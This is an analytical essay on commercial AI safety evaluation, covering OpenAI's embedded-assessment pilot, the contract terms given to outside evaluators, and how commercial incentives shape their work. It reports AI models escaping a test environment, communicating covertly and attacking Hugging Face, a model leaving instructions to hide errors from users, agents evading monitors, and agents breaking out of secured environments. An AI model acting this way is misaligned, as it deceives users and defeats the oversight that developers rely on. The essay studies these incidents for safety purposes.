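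The new Alignment Journal won't fill the gap for most commercial research. According to a later announcement, it will reject without review interpretability papers that only report what researchers found in a model, tests of models' tendencies that add no new theory or concept, and most papers about benchmarks or attacks. It welcomes rigorous studies of misalignment in frontier systems, so Apollo's paper on reward-seeking might qualify, but a report that OpenAI's latest model schemes no more than the last one probably wouldn't.

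A report on a particular model has to come out quickly, since it's most useful before developers and customers start relying on that model. A claim about how neural networks work in general can wait a few months for review, and other researchers may build on it for years. Companies could publish such claims quickly and still submit them to a conference or journal afterwards.

Whichever route a company chooses, outsiders need something to test, as Google DeepMind's team had when it found the flaw in the Berkeley probe. Alignment Journal recommends that researchers share their code and data, and will use its reviewer abstracts to warn readers when they haven't.

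## Can a company judge the models of its own customer?

Readers who can't check an evaluator's evidence have to trust its judgement, so it matters who pays the evaluator and who decides what it sees. When a developer brings in outsiders to test its models, the developer often both pays them and decides what they see.

Payment from the developer can distort an evaluator's results even if nobody asks for a favourable report. Suppose a developer hires two honest evaluators, and one judges doubtful results more harshly. If the developer gives its next contract to the other, the harsher one loses income. After a few years, the evaluators still in business will tend to be the lenient ones. Refusing payment doesn't completely solve the problem, because an unpaid evaluator still needs the developer's permission to test unreleased models.

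Companies also pay their financial auditors, but an auditor who can't see enough of the accounts can decline to give an opinion, which investors treat as a warning. AI evaluators are still negotiating for similar standing. OpenAI's pilot of embedded assessments, announced in November 2026, is a useful test case because it engaged two public benefit corporations (Apollo and Goodfire) and two nonprofits (METR and Transluce) at the same time.

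### Payment and access

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault. An evaluator with full access would find the fault 80% of the time if it existed, and never reports a fault that isn't there. If this evaluator finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 5%

The same formula applies to an evaluator who plays down some findings to please the developer and to an honest one who sees less.

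| Evaluator | Share of faults reported | Chance of a fault after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Full access, reports everything it finds | 80% | 5% |
| Full access, plays down a quarter of what it finds | 60% | 9% |
| Narrow access, reports everything it finds | 30% | 15% |

These numbers are invented, but they show that narrow access can make a clean report less informative than moderate bias would. Outsiders can also judge access more easily than bias, because an evaluator can publish a list of what it saw but may not notice its own bias.

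### OpenAI's rules for outside testers

In November 2025 OpenAI published its rules for outside testers. It offered to pay all of them, in money or by covering the cost of using its models, though some declined. Payment never depended on the results. In a survey of AI companies that summer, OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it paid some private consultants on this basis. In the same survey, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI preferred not to name its testers, and xAI said it had commissioned no outside testing of the model in question before release.

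Making payment independent of results rules out the crudest kind of influence. It doesn't affect who gets the next contract.

The rules on publishing are stricter. Under the contract excerpts OpenAI released, testers may use their work for research and academic publication only if the use is noncommercial and OpenAI approves it in writing first. The outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract are confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. A developer can catch real mistakes this way, but it can also dispute the accuracy of criticism of its own product.

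A ban on commercial use affects a safety company more than it affects a university. Under terms like these, Apollo couldn't freely build what it learned from an unreleased OpenAI model into Watcher, the monitoring product it sells.

Testers have more freedom once a model is public. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that testers could then test the model and publish without OpenAI's approval. But OpenAI keeps the final say over its system cards, where many of Apollo's findings have appeared.

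Nonprofits that take no money from developers accept similar limits. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies shared their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved the non-public details METR could disclose.

### Why evaluators wanted to work inside

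Until 2026, outside testers mostly saw a model shortly before its release. An incident that July made testing only at that stage look inadequate. OpenAI disclosed that a group of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, recounts that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

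The trouble had begun about two months earlier, when models still in training found a way to reach the internet without permission. Apollo Research argued in September that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught this, and called for embedded evaluators with the same level of access as an employee. OpenAI's own findings provide another reason to look at training. While being trained, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

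Early attempts to work inside OpenAI were brief. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days on site investigating the Hugging Face incident. The three had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a person's.

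METR and Redwood Research had more time to test OpenAI's monitoring system, from 21 July to 11 August. One weakness could have let agents evade monitoring for hundreds of actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed.

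On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic had just made a similar pledge. OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November.

### The four agreements

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes large parts of OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements. Much less is public about Goodfire's and METR's agreements, and press coverage of the pilot gives no payment terms for Apollo, Goodfire or METR.

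| | Apollo (PBC) | Goodfire (PBC) | METR (nonprofit) | Transluce (nonprofit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Analyse models' internals to monitor and debug training | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a wider test of monitors awaits agreement | Assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
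| Length | Four months, with a team of six | Not reported | Not reported | Six weeks; about eight more planned for early 2027 |
| Access | Selected models, versions saved during training, training data and monitoring records | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models and their raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
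| Payment | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported; METR's policy is to take no funding from AI companies | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Choice of staff | OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to; Apollo can suggest others | Not reported | Not reported | OpenAI approves Transluce's team |
| Redaction | OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI redacts confidential information | OpenAI redacts confidential information | OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove non-public information; Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
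| Main audience | The public | OpenAI's own researchers | Not reported | OpenAI and the public |
| Promised reports | Two: one on training incentives; one on evaluations, internal use and detectability | Findings as the work progresses | Not reported | One public report; an unredacted version for OpenAI's safety committee |

Apollo's team will have about 24 months of staff time, roughly 17 times as much as METR and Redwood had for their test of the monitors. That should allow much deeper work if OpenAI provides enough to study.

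It isn't clear whether Apollo and Goodfire are receiving money, though OpenAI's 2025 policy suggests that OpenAI offered to pay them. Transluce's decision is the clearest of the four because its announcement distinguishes payment to the organisation and its staff, which Transluce refused, from the computing and equipment it needed for the work.

### Legal form or contract?

The terms of the agreements seem to depend more on the work than on legal form. Apollo and Goodfire are both PBCs, but Apollo's terms are closer to those of Transluce, a nonprofit. Apollo and Transluce are each checking OpenAI's safety work and reporting to the public. Goodfire's main job is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models, which Zvi Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

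Goodfire could still make OpenAI's models safer. Engineers who learn about a problem during training may be able to fix it before anyone writes a report. But a supplier that helps build a model is badly placed to judge it publicly, just as an accountant shouldn't audit books they helped to prepare. OpenAI calls all four organisations independent assessors, which makes Goodfire's role sound more like Apollo's than it is.

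Nonprofit status doesn't guarantee better terms either. In the summer, METR and Redwood, both nonprofits, couldn't independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. Apollo, a company, later signed an agreement that lets it explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce, another nonprofit, got a similar right but also accepted a complete ban on publishing results about internal-only models.

Legal form probably has more effect on payment. METR and Transluce rely mainly on donations, so they can afford to turn down OpenAI's money, while investors in Apollo and Goodfire expect those companies to earn revenue. Goodfire has another reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which has explored buying it.

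Commercial interests can also push an evaluator towards alarming findings. If Apollo found that OpenAI's safeguards missed covert behaviour, the finding might help Apollo sell Watcher.

Four agreements are too few to separate these influences. The assessors have different tasks, and some need more sensitive material than others. METR may also have more bargaining power than a lesser-known nonprofit. Still, a reader can learn much more about what an assessor can find and publish from its contract than from its legal form.

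### Can OpenAI remove bad news?

Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of the investigation. However, under Apollo's terms, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not "simply because a finding is unfavorable". OpenAI may also withhold data from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it agreed not to do so merely because the data might look bad, UA.News reports.

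Transluce keeps editorial control of its report. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can say publicly if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

Still, an unfavourable finding could go unpublished for a permitted reason. Transluce couldn't publish a finding that an internal-only model lied to its users. Most evidence about an unreleased model is also confidential, so OpenAI could usually have part of a finding removed without objecting that it was unfavourable. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether OpenAI had a real security concern or was using security as an excuse.

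Information from employees has its own rule. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if it could confirm it independently or if OpenAI formally attested to it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. Readers would know that something was missing but might not learn what, which is still an improvement on the summer test.

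The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an employee might be mistaken or describe only part of a system. But it works best for facts that are on record. An engineer's worry that colleagues are ignoring a warning may be useful to an evaluator even if nobody can document it.

### The dispute over employee-like access

Many safety researchers thought the pilot fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety nonprofit Nightingale, called the assessors' access very narrow and said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None had access to OpenAI's internal Slack, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee outside the approved group contacted Apollo, Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

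In the Hugging Face case, an OpenAI team noticed agents communicating on an improvised message board as early as May but didn't understand the significance. An outside evaluator with access to staff Slack messages might have asked about it then. But those messages could also contain trade secrets, personal matters and legal advice, so OpenAI has reasons to limit access that are unrelated to hiding safety problems.

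Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for the two outside evaluators who investigated the incident, until OpenAI fired him and two other safety researchers. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to walk back. Mikita Balesni, who was also fired, recalled asking colleagues why the auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman's promise. OpenAI denies that it fired the three for raising safety concerns, according to Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*.

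OpenAI responded to criticism of the pilot by saying that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. A spokesperson told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't already approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

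These answers don't show that OpenAI has kept the September promise. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot as a first step and praised the choice of assessors, but noted that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. An assessor checking this might have asked why the monitors that read models' reasoning weren't running on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack.

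Apollo has become more critical in public. When it announced its agreement, it called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access but said the terms didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. In early December, its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

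Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said the evaluators had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused.

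Meinke and Chen could both be describing the access accurately. OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run would give Apollo a great deal to read, but it would still be only one part of one model's training. Whether this access is enough depends on which of its four claims Apollo is checking.

| Claim | What one reinforcement learning run could show | What Apollo would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers | Whether rewards in that run favoured covert behaviour | Evidence from other stages of training |
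| Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion | How versions saved during that run behave when tested | The finished model, in realistic settings |
| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | Very little | Records of what models did when OpenAI's staff used them |
| Safeguards could detect the reasoning behind subversion | Whether monitors caught suspicious reasoning in that run | Tests in which models try to hide their reasoning |

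The assessment has two stages, and Apollo may get more material for the second. If it doesn't, Nightingale's researchers expect Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. That would still be much more useful than a confident report based on one run.

Meinke's complaint is also evidence of Apollo's independence, because a company desperate to keep OpenAI as a customer would be unlikely to criticise it publicly during an assessment. But Apollo was bargaining for better terms, so the complaint is weak evidence about how it will word the final reports.

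### Zico Kolter and Gray Swan

Gray Swan has the reverse conflict, because one of its founders helps oversee a customer. Zico Kolter chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a four-person panel with the authority to halt the release of AI systems it finds unsafe (Fortune, 2025). When he joined OpenAI's board, the company disclosed that he was Gray Swan's chief technical advisor.

Kolter still chaired the committee in September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain. The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which oversees OpenAI's business. He is the only Foundation director who doesn't also sit on the company's board. In the trial between Elon Musk and Altman, he testified that the committee had formally asked OpenAI to delay models twice, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back.

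Gray Swan tests models for OpenAI, so the committee may have to judge a model's safety partly on evidence from a company that its chair, Kolter, co-founded. If Gray Swan missed a serious weakness, Kolter might find it awkward to say so. OpenAI's managers might also hesitate to replace Gray Swan with a competitor while he chairs a committee that can delay their releases. There is no public evidence that either has happened.

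The conflict could make Kolter stricter rather than more lenient, because Gray Swan earns money from finding weaknesses and could benefit if the committee demanded more testing. More testing might make OpenAI's models safer, but the committee would still need to choose the tests on their merits.

It isn't clear from public accounts whether Kolter steps aside when the committee considers Gray Swan's work. He could easily stay out of decisions about its contracts, but it would be harder to stay out of every release decision that uses its results, because the four-person committee would lose one of its leading experts on attacks against AI models. As a reasonable compromise, Kolter could explain the technical evidence while another member led the judgement on Gray Swan's tests.

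The pilot makes the need for clear rules more urgent. Transluce can take disputes over access and redactions to the committee, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. If Apollo's disputes also go to the committee, a co-founder of Gray Swan, which competes with Apollo in agent monitoring, could help decide what Apollo may see or publish.

The committee may also lack the time to use such reports well. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has dedicated staff to help oversee the company, and the committee's members serve part-time. The METR and Redwood report is 61 pages long, and the pilot will produce several more reports. Giving an independent committee unredacted reports protects the public only if someone there can read them carefully and act on them.

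### Remedies

Developers and evaluators could start by publishing the terms in a common format. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum operating conditions. It also plans to report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If all four assessors did the same, readers could compare their reports without piecing the terms together from announcements and online arguments.

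A standard could also strengthen evaluators' bargaining position. If Apollo refuses poor terms but another evaluator accepts them, OpenAI can still say that it has had an independent assessment. That would be harder if most respected evaluators refused to work below the same minimum. Merely describing a contract under AEF-1 wouldn't have that effect.

Evaluators should also disclose what the customer pays them, preferably as a share of their income. A $500,000 fee would be 1% of income for an organisation that receives $50 million a year, but 10% for one that receives $5 million. The smaller organisation would have much more to lose by upsetting the customer. Safety companies should include product sales, because a developer could pay nothing for an assessment and still be a large customer for monitoring software.

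OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among its protocols. CNA reports that AI companies worry embedded evaluators could take secrets to a rival. A cool off period before an evaluator joins a competitor would address that. The public has more reason to worry about evaluators who hope for a job at the developer they are assessing, which calls for a cool off period before they can work there.

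Safety companies need a cooling-off period that covers the whole organisation. A researcher at Goodfire or Apollo might never apply for a job at OpenAI, but the company could still win a large contract from OpenAI soon after a favourable report. The company could agree to wait, say, a year after an assessment before selling the developer anything new. A young company could lose one of its few large customers that way, so many would probably choose to sell products and leave public assessments to others.

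Under pooled payment, developers would pay into a common fund and an independent body would choose the evaluators, so an evaluator's income would not depend on one developer's goodwill. If the body picked at random from four qualified organisations, each would have a one-in-four chance of the next assignment, however harsh its last report had been. In practice, the body would have to match evaluators to tasks, since an expert in model internals may be poorly suited to investigating how staff responded to an incident. It would also need a way to remove bad evaluators without punishing strict ones.

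Governments could pay instead, but this would solve only part of the problem. Britain's AI Security Institute is publicly funded but still couldn't confirm OpenAI's fix for the GPT-5.5 jailbreak. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says the pilot supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which include independent assessments of its safety controls. Such an agreement could guarantee a meaningful assessment only if it specified what evaluators can see and let someone other than the developer settle disputes about access.

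## Do customers pay for the work that reduces extreme risk?

Better contracts would help evaluators report honestly, but customers still have to want the work. Most businesses that buy from safety companies are trying to avoid immediate problems such as leaked data and deleted files. The disagreement over for-profit safety research is mostly about whether that money also makes a catastrophe less likely. Hobbhahn argued in January 2026 that it can. He published his essay alongside the news that Apollo was becoming a company, so he was also defending his own decision.

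### Hobbhahn's argument

In this essay, Hobbhahn uses "AGI" to mean AI that could automate AI safety research, for example by running a project that would take a human expert six months or longer. He is less sure that his argument holds for far more capable AI.

Few customers ask whether a model is scheming, Hobbhahn says, but many want to stop it leaking secrets or being jailbroken. He thinks some products, such as adaptable monitors, help with both problems, because the hard part is often inventing the method. Researchers also learn faster from common failures, because they have many more examples.

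He then argues that future systems will resemble today's. He expects AGI to be a transformer too, trained with far more reinforcement learning on long tasks. There may be breakthroughs in memory and in learning on the job, but he doesn't expect them to change the basic design. Even if people can no longer read a model's reasoning, he thinks the code and English that agents send to other software will probably stay readable for longer, so a monitor could still check their actions.

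If AI takes over more and more of the economy, the people overseeing it will need tools to keep it safe, and Hobbhahn thinks this could create a huge industry. He compares it with IT security, which is about 5–10% the size of the IT market. Safety's share of the AI market could be much lower if alignment turns out to be easy, or much higher if safety concerns are all that stop businesses from using very capable systems.

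Automated research also needs capital. Hobbhahn expected that an organisation could spend $10–100 million on computing for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027. He wanted philanthropists to pay for some of this, but guessed that venture investors usually move faster.

Finally, he gives three reasons why people who care about extreme risk should found these companies themselves. Safety products might take years to appear without a special effort to create the market. The people who best understand the dangers mostly work at nonprofits and frontier labs. And someone has to prepare for a catastrophe before any customer has experienced one, which a purely profit-driven company has little reason to do.

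### What the argument depends on

Hobbhahn's argument depends mostly on customers wanting work that also reduces extreme risk, and on future AI systems resembling present ones. He calls the resemblance "a very load-bearing assumption" and says that people who think safety requires theoretical breakthroughs shouldn't be convinced. He also accepts that AGI safety products are "an actively bad idea" if commercial incentives differ too much from the aim of reducing extreme risk.

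A large market and plenty of capital can't rescue the argument if the lessons don't carry over. Suppose a company's researchers spend a share *s* of their time on its product and the rest on extreme risk, and a fraction *t* of the product work also helps with extreme risk. Suppose, too, that commercial success makes the team *g* times as large as it would have been on donations. Compared with a donor-funded team that works only on extreme risk, the company does this many times as much useful work:

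*g* × [(1 − *s*) + *s* × *t*]

The table assumes that the product takes 80% of the researchers' time.

| Product work that carries over (*t*) | Useful work per researcher | Growth needed to match the donor-funded team |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 0.28 | 3.6 times |
| None | 0.20 | 5 times |
| −30% (the product adds to the danger) | −0.04 | No amount is enough |

The numbers are invented, but they show why Hobbhahn's condition matters. If a company's product adds enough to the danger, the company does more harm as it grows.

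A commenter on Hobbhahn's essay argued that founders should build whatever sells, then come back a year later with more money and a larger team to build a safety product. This could work even if none of the earlier work carried over, provided the company grew enough and returned to safety work. Hobbhahn worries about motivated reasoning in such plans. Founders can nearly always find an argument that a profitable detour will help safety in the long run, and sometimes they will be right, which makes the bad arguments harder to spot.

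The need for investors' money is less certain than it was when Hobbhahn wrote. Carol argues in *Don't default to nonprofit* that growth matters more than a charity's tax advantages. Tax relief can make a donation worth up to 59% more, while a 10% chance of growing tenfold raises an organisation's expected size by 90%. But a grantmaker at Longview Philanthropy, speaking personally, replied that donors may soon have more money than good projects to fund, which would make this an unusually good time to start an ambitious nonprofit. The forecast that philanthropy will roughly triple in 2026 supports this view. Carol doubts that more money would make grantmakers faster, since they may be held back mainly by fear of funding something harmful or poor.

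Frontier labs have much more computing power than universities or commercial safety companies. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, AI companies have effectively admitted that they will have to hand safety work to AI once their systems start improving themselves. Outside investors could pay for independent checks on that work, but most of the work itself will probably happen inside the labs.

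### What a customer would pay for

Businesses buy IT security because intruders attack them all the time and the businesses bear much of the damage. They would bear only a small part of the damage from an AI catastrophe.

Suppose a monitor lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 1 in 10,000. The monitor is worth $10 million a year to society. But if losing $1 billion would bankrupt the customer, its owners can't lose more than that, so the monitor is worth at most $100,000 a year to them. A customer that considered only its own losses would pay at most 1% of what the monitor is worth to society.

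A safety industry could therefore become very large and still do little about extreme risk. If businesses spent $100 billion a year on AI, Hobbhahn's comparison would imply $5–10 billion for safety. If 1% of that went to reducing extreme risk, that would be $50–100 million, at most a quarter of what Coefficient Giving gave away in 2025.

Hobbhahn's way around this problem is the overlap in demand. When a customer buys a monitor to prevent leaks, everyone else gets some free protection from worse harms. This works only to the extent that the same product serves both purposes.

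Legal pressure could make customers pay for more safety work. *Why AI safety should be for profit* argues that lawsuits and fines turn safety into an ordinary business expense. When xAI's chatbot Grok began producing sexualised images of real people in late 2025, xAI at first dismissed press enquiries with an automated reply, then restricted the feature after California's attorney general opened an investigation. Legal pressure can work, but here it came after the harm. It also has less effect on the largest risks, because a fine adds little deterrent when the disaster would bankrupt the company anyway.

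### Safety work that pays for itself

An "alignment tax" is the extra cost of making an AI system aligned. *The case for a negative alignment tax* suggests that some alignment techniques may also make a system more capable, so a developer would want them even if it didn't care about safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a good example because it also made chatbots more useful.

*Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* gives a more commercial version of this idea. It defines an alignment tax as an investment that a company expects to help align very powerful AI, but that lowers its profits over the next 3–12 months. An alignment windfall is also expected to help, but raises profits over that period. Companies can only choose from the techniques they know about, so a researcher who discovers a windfall can change what companies do without persuading them to care more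 about safety.

This is probably the best argument for commercial interpretability. If Goodfire can reduce hallucinations by reading a model's internals, developers will pay for better ways to read them. But the definition's time limit excludes a lot of research. Work that will matter only when models are much more capable won't raise profits within a year, so it remains a tax however valuable it turns out to be. Ordinary companies will adopt a windfall for their own reasons once somebody has found it, so a safety company contributes mainly by finding it sooner.

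### Drift towards ordinary reliability

Kat Woods, who advises people on AI safety careers, argues in *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org?* that for-profits "massively distort your incentives". Nonprofits have to please funders, who usually want to improve the world too, while companies have to please customers, who mostly want to improve their own lives right away. Woods thinks founders can start a company but should try a nonprofit first.

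Hobbhahn describes two ways the drift could happen. A company that set out to sell safety evaluations to frontier labs might switch to capability tests or training tasks because the labs will pay more for them. Or it might find that there are too few labs to support it and build something else for ordinary businesses. *AI Safety Needs Startups* suggests products ranging from interpretability tools for frontier models to hallucination detection for businesses, which shows how easy such a move would be.

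Carol replies that customers at least provide a regular check. A nonprofit may wait 3–12 months between fundraising rounds, and then hears from grantmakers who are guessing what other people will need. A company can learn within days whether people want its product. Customer feedback helps the company discover that a monitor is slow or annoying, but the company learns little from it about dangers its customers haven't encountered.

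### Safer products and faster deployment

Another commenter on Hobbhahn's essay, who was considering building safety monitors, wondered whether the monitors would mainly make AI more reliable for businesses that might otherwise use it less. Apollo Research's *Introducing Watcher for AI oversight* gives this worry some support, because it promises customers a way to avoid the trade-off between productivity and safety.

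Hobbhahn agreed that good monitors could make AI applications more capable. But he thought they were unlikely to advance the most capable models, since the labs already have hundreds of people working on that full-time. He also saw little harm in other companies writing software faster. The commenter replied that better monitors would still make the underlying models more profitable to develop.

Hobbhahn's reply is convincing for a small company like Apollo, but it fits badly with his forecast of a huge industry. If businesses needed safety tools so much that they spent 5–10% of their AI budgets on them, those tools would make much of the other 90–95% of that spending possible. A better reply is that the labs would supply monitors anyway, as Anthropic already does with auto mode. In that case, independent companies wouldn't speed up deployment much, and they would give customers a check that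 didn't come from the model's developer.

### Would other companies do the work anyway?

Many companies are already building tools to monitor AI agents. Bratton reports in *'Guardian' Apps Aim to Stop AI Agents From Going Rogue* that agents have caused security problems and outages even at Meta and Amazon, and that the software company ServiceNow and a number of start-ups are building AI to monitor them. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator has funded 106 companies connected with monitoring agents, according to Inc. Russia. Many of the tools on sale come from ordinary software engineering. For example, Arize AX, listed in CRN's *The 10 Coolest AI Observability And Governance Tools Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026), shows developers where an agent made an error or responded slowly.

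Agent monitoring is therefore less likely to depend on founders who worry about extreme risk, but those founders may still build different monitors. Watcher Live covers 13 kinds of failure, including attempts to disable oversight, gain unauthorised privileges and start other agents outside the monitoring system. A model trying to escape human control might do all three. A company that only wanted to reduce its customers' outages would have less reason to look for these attempts.

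Evaluation is a harder test of Hobbhahn's claim that purely profit-driven firms would do the work worse. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced in September that Accenture would test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, as much as Coefficient gave away in 2025.

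Accenture, which has about 799,000 staff and $70 billion in annual revenue, was not founded to prevent an AI catastrophe. It acquired much of its AI safety expertise by buying Faculty, a British firm that had tested models for leading labs, in a deal worth about $1 billion, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Accenture To Buy UK AI Group Faculty In Billion Dollar Deal*. So a large company can buy at least some of the knowledge that Hobbhahn thought it would lack.

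Accenture's independence is open to question. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

Hobbhahn predicted that the market would be slow to appear without a special effort. Anthropic made its deal eight months after his essay. CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation* reports that by then agents had broken out of secured environments, and regulators, companies and researchers were putting pressure on developers. Those incidents probably did more to create the demand than any founder's sales effort, although Apollo and METR had already helped work out how to do the tests.

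If ordinary companies can meet the demand, safety companies may be hiring people who are needed more on other problems. *Transformer* reports an estimate that about 100 full-time researchers were thinking seriously about catastrophic AI risk when OpenAI introduced GPT-1 in 2018, and says the number had grown sixfold, to about 600, by 2025. A company that hired 30 of them would take 5% of the field. Hobbhahn replies that a company without such people would struggle to build really good safety tools. Carol adds that shares may attract people who would never have joined a nonprofit. Safety research loses nobody when Apollo hires an engineer from an advertising firm, but hiring a safety theorist may leave a problem with nobody working on it.

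### Mission-led companies as profit-maximisers

A more pessimistic view is that founders' intentions hardly matter. Frontier AI needs so much computing power that only investors and technology companies looking for a profit can pay for it. If a lab held back a valuable model for ethical reasons, its backers could take their money and chips to a competitor. The lab therefore has to behave like any other profit-maximiser, regardless of its charter. Critics often cite OpenAI, which by 2024 had removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing.

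*Why AI safety should be for profit* cites Anthropic as a counterexample, because it kept its safeguards when the US government demanded their removal, even though a $200 million contract was at risk. The case isn't conclusive, since a profit-maximising company might have done the same if it thought a reputation for integrity was worth more than the contract.

The view fits frontier labs better than safety companies, which need far less computing power and can stay small. But it becomes more plausible for a safety company as it raises more money. Suppose investors pushed the company in the table to spend all its time on the product, and only 10% of that work carried over. Useful work per researcher would fall from 0.28 to 0.10, and the company would have to be ten times as large as the donor-funded team to match it. Even a company that only maximised profit would keep doing the research that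 customers pay for, so only its other research would be lost.

### Three kinds of research

How much customers' money helps reduce extreme risk depends on the kind of research it funds. The table compares three kinds by who would pay, how soon a failure would become apparent, and whether the lessons are likely to hold for more capable systems.

| | Agent monitoring | Detecting rare deception | Basic theory |
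|---|---|---|---|
| Who would pay? | Businesses that use agents; frontier labs | A few frontier labs; donors; governments | Donors and governments |
| How soon would failure show? | Often within days | Perhaps never, until it matters | Possibly after decades, though a wrong proof can fail at once |
| Would the lessons carry over? | Partly | Uncertain, because models can learn to hide | Best of the three, if the theory describes real systems |

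Hobbhahn considers **agent monitoring** the most obvious candidate for an AGI safety product, though he said in January that nobody had yet verified this in practice. He describes the danger to companies as an insider risk. In ODSC's *Marius Hobbhahn on AI Coding Agents, Insider Risk, and Real-Time Control*, he imagines someone replacing the model behind a company's coding agent with an otherwise identical one whose goal is to destroy the company. He thinks it could do so within a few hours with only the agent's existing access, for example by publishing private code or selling the company's access keys. A security manager can understand that threat without having a view about AGI.

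A customer will quickly find out if a monitor lets an agent delete a live database. Disasters that didn't happen are harder to value, and Apollo Research acknowledges that buyers have trouble judging whether a monitor is worth its price. Apollo's figure of 93% of serious failures caught comes from an artificial test, in which it inserted failures of different severity into real coding sessions and scored 1,965 actions from 900 sessions. Researchers therefore know the right answers, but the inserted failures are ones that Apollo thought of.

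Apollo distinguishes between two kinds of harm. An agent can cause direct damage, such as leaking data or taking down a service, or its behaviour can be a sign that it no longer follows the user's intentions. Most failures today are direct damage, but Apollo expects loss of control over the agent to become the main problem as agents work for longer on their own. A company that improves its monitor only by studying today's complaints will therefore collect many examples of direct damage, such as deleted files, but few of loss of control.

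In *Apollo's product vision* (2026), Apollo Research hopes to keep up by moving from single coding agents to teams of agents, and then to whole organisations of them. Agents in these organisations might learn to deceive if they were accidentally rewarded for hiding failures. Each stage could have paying customers, so Apollo could find out whether its methods still worked before AGI arrived.

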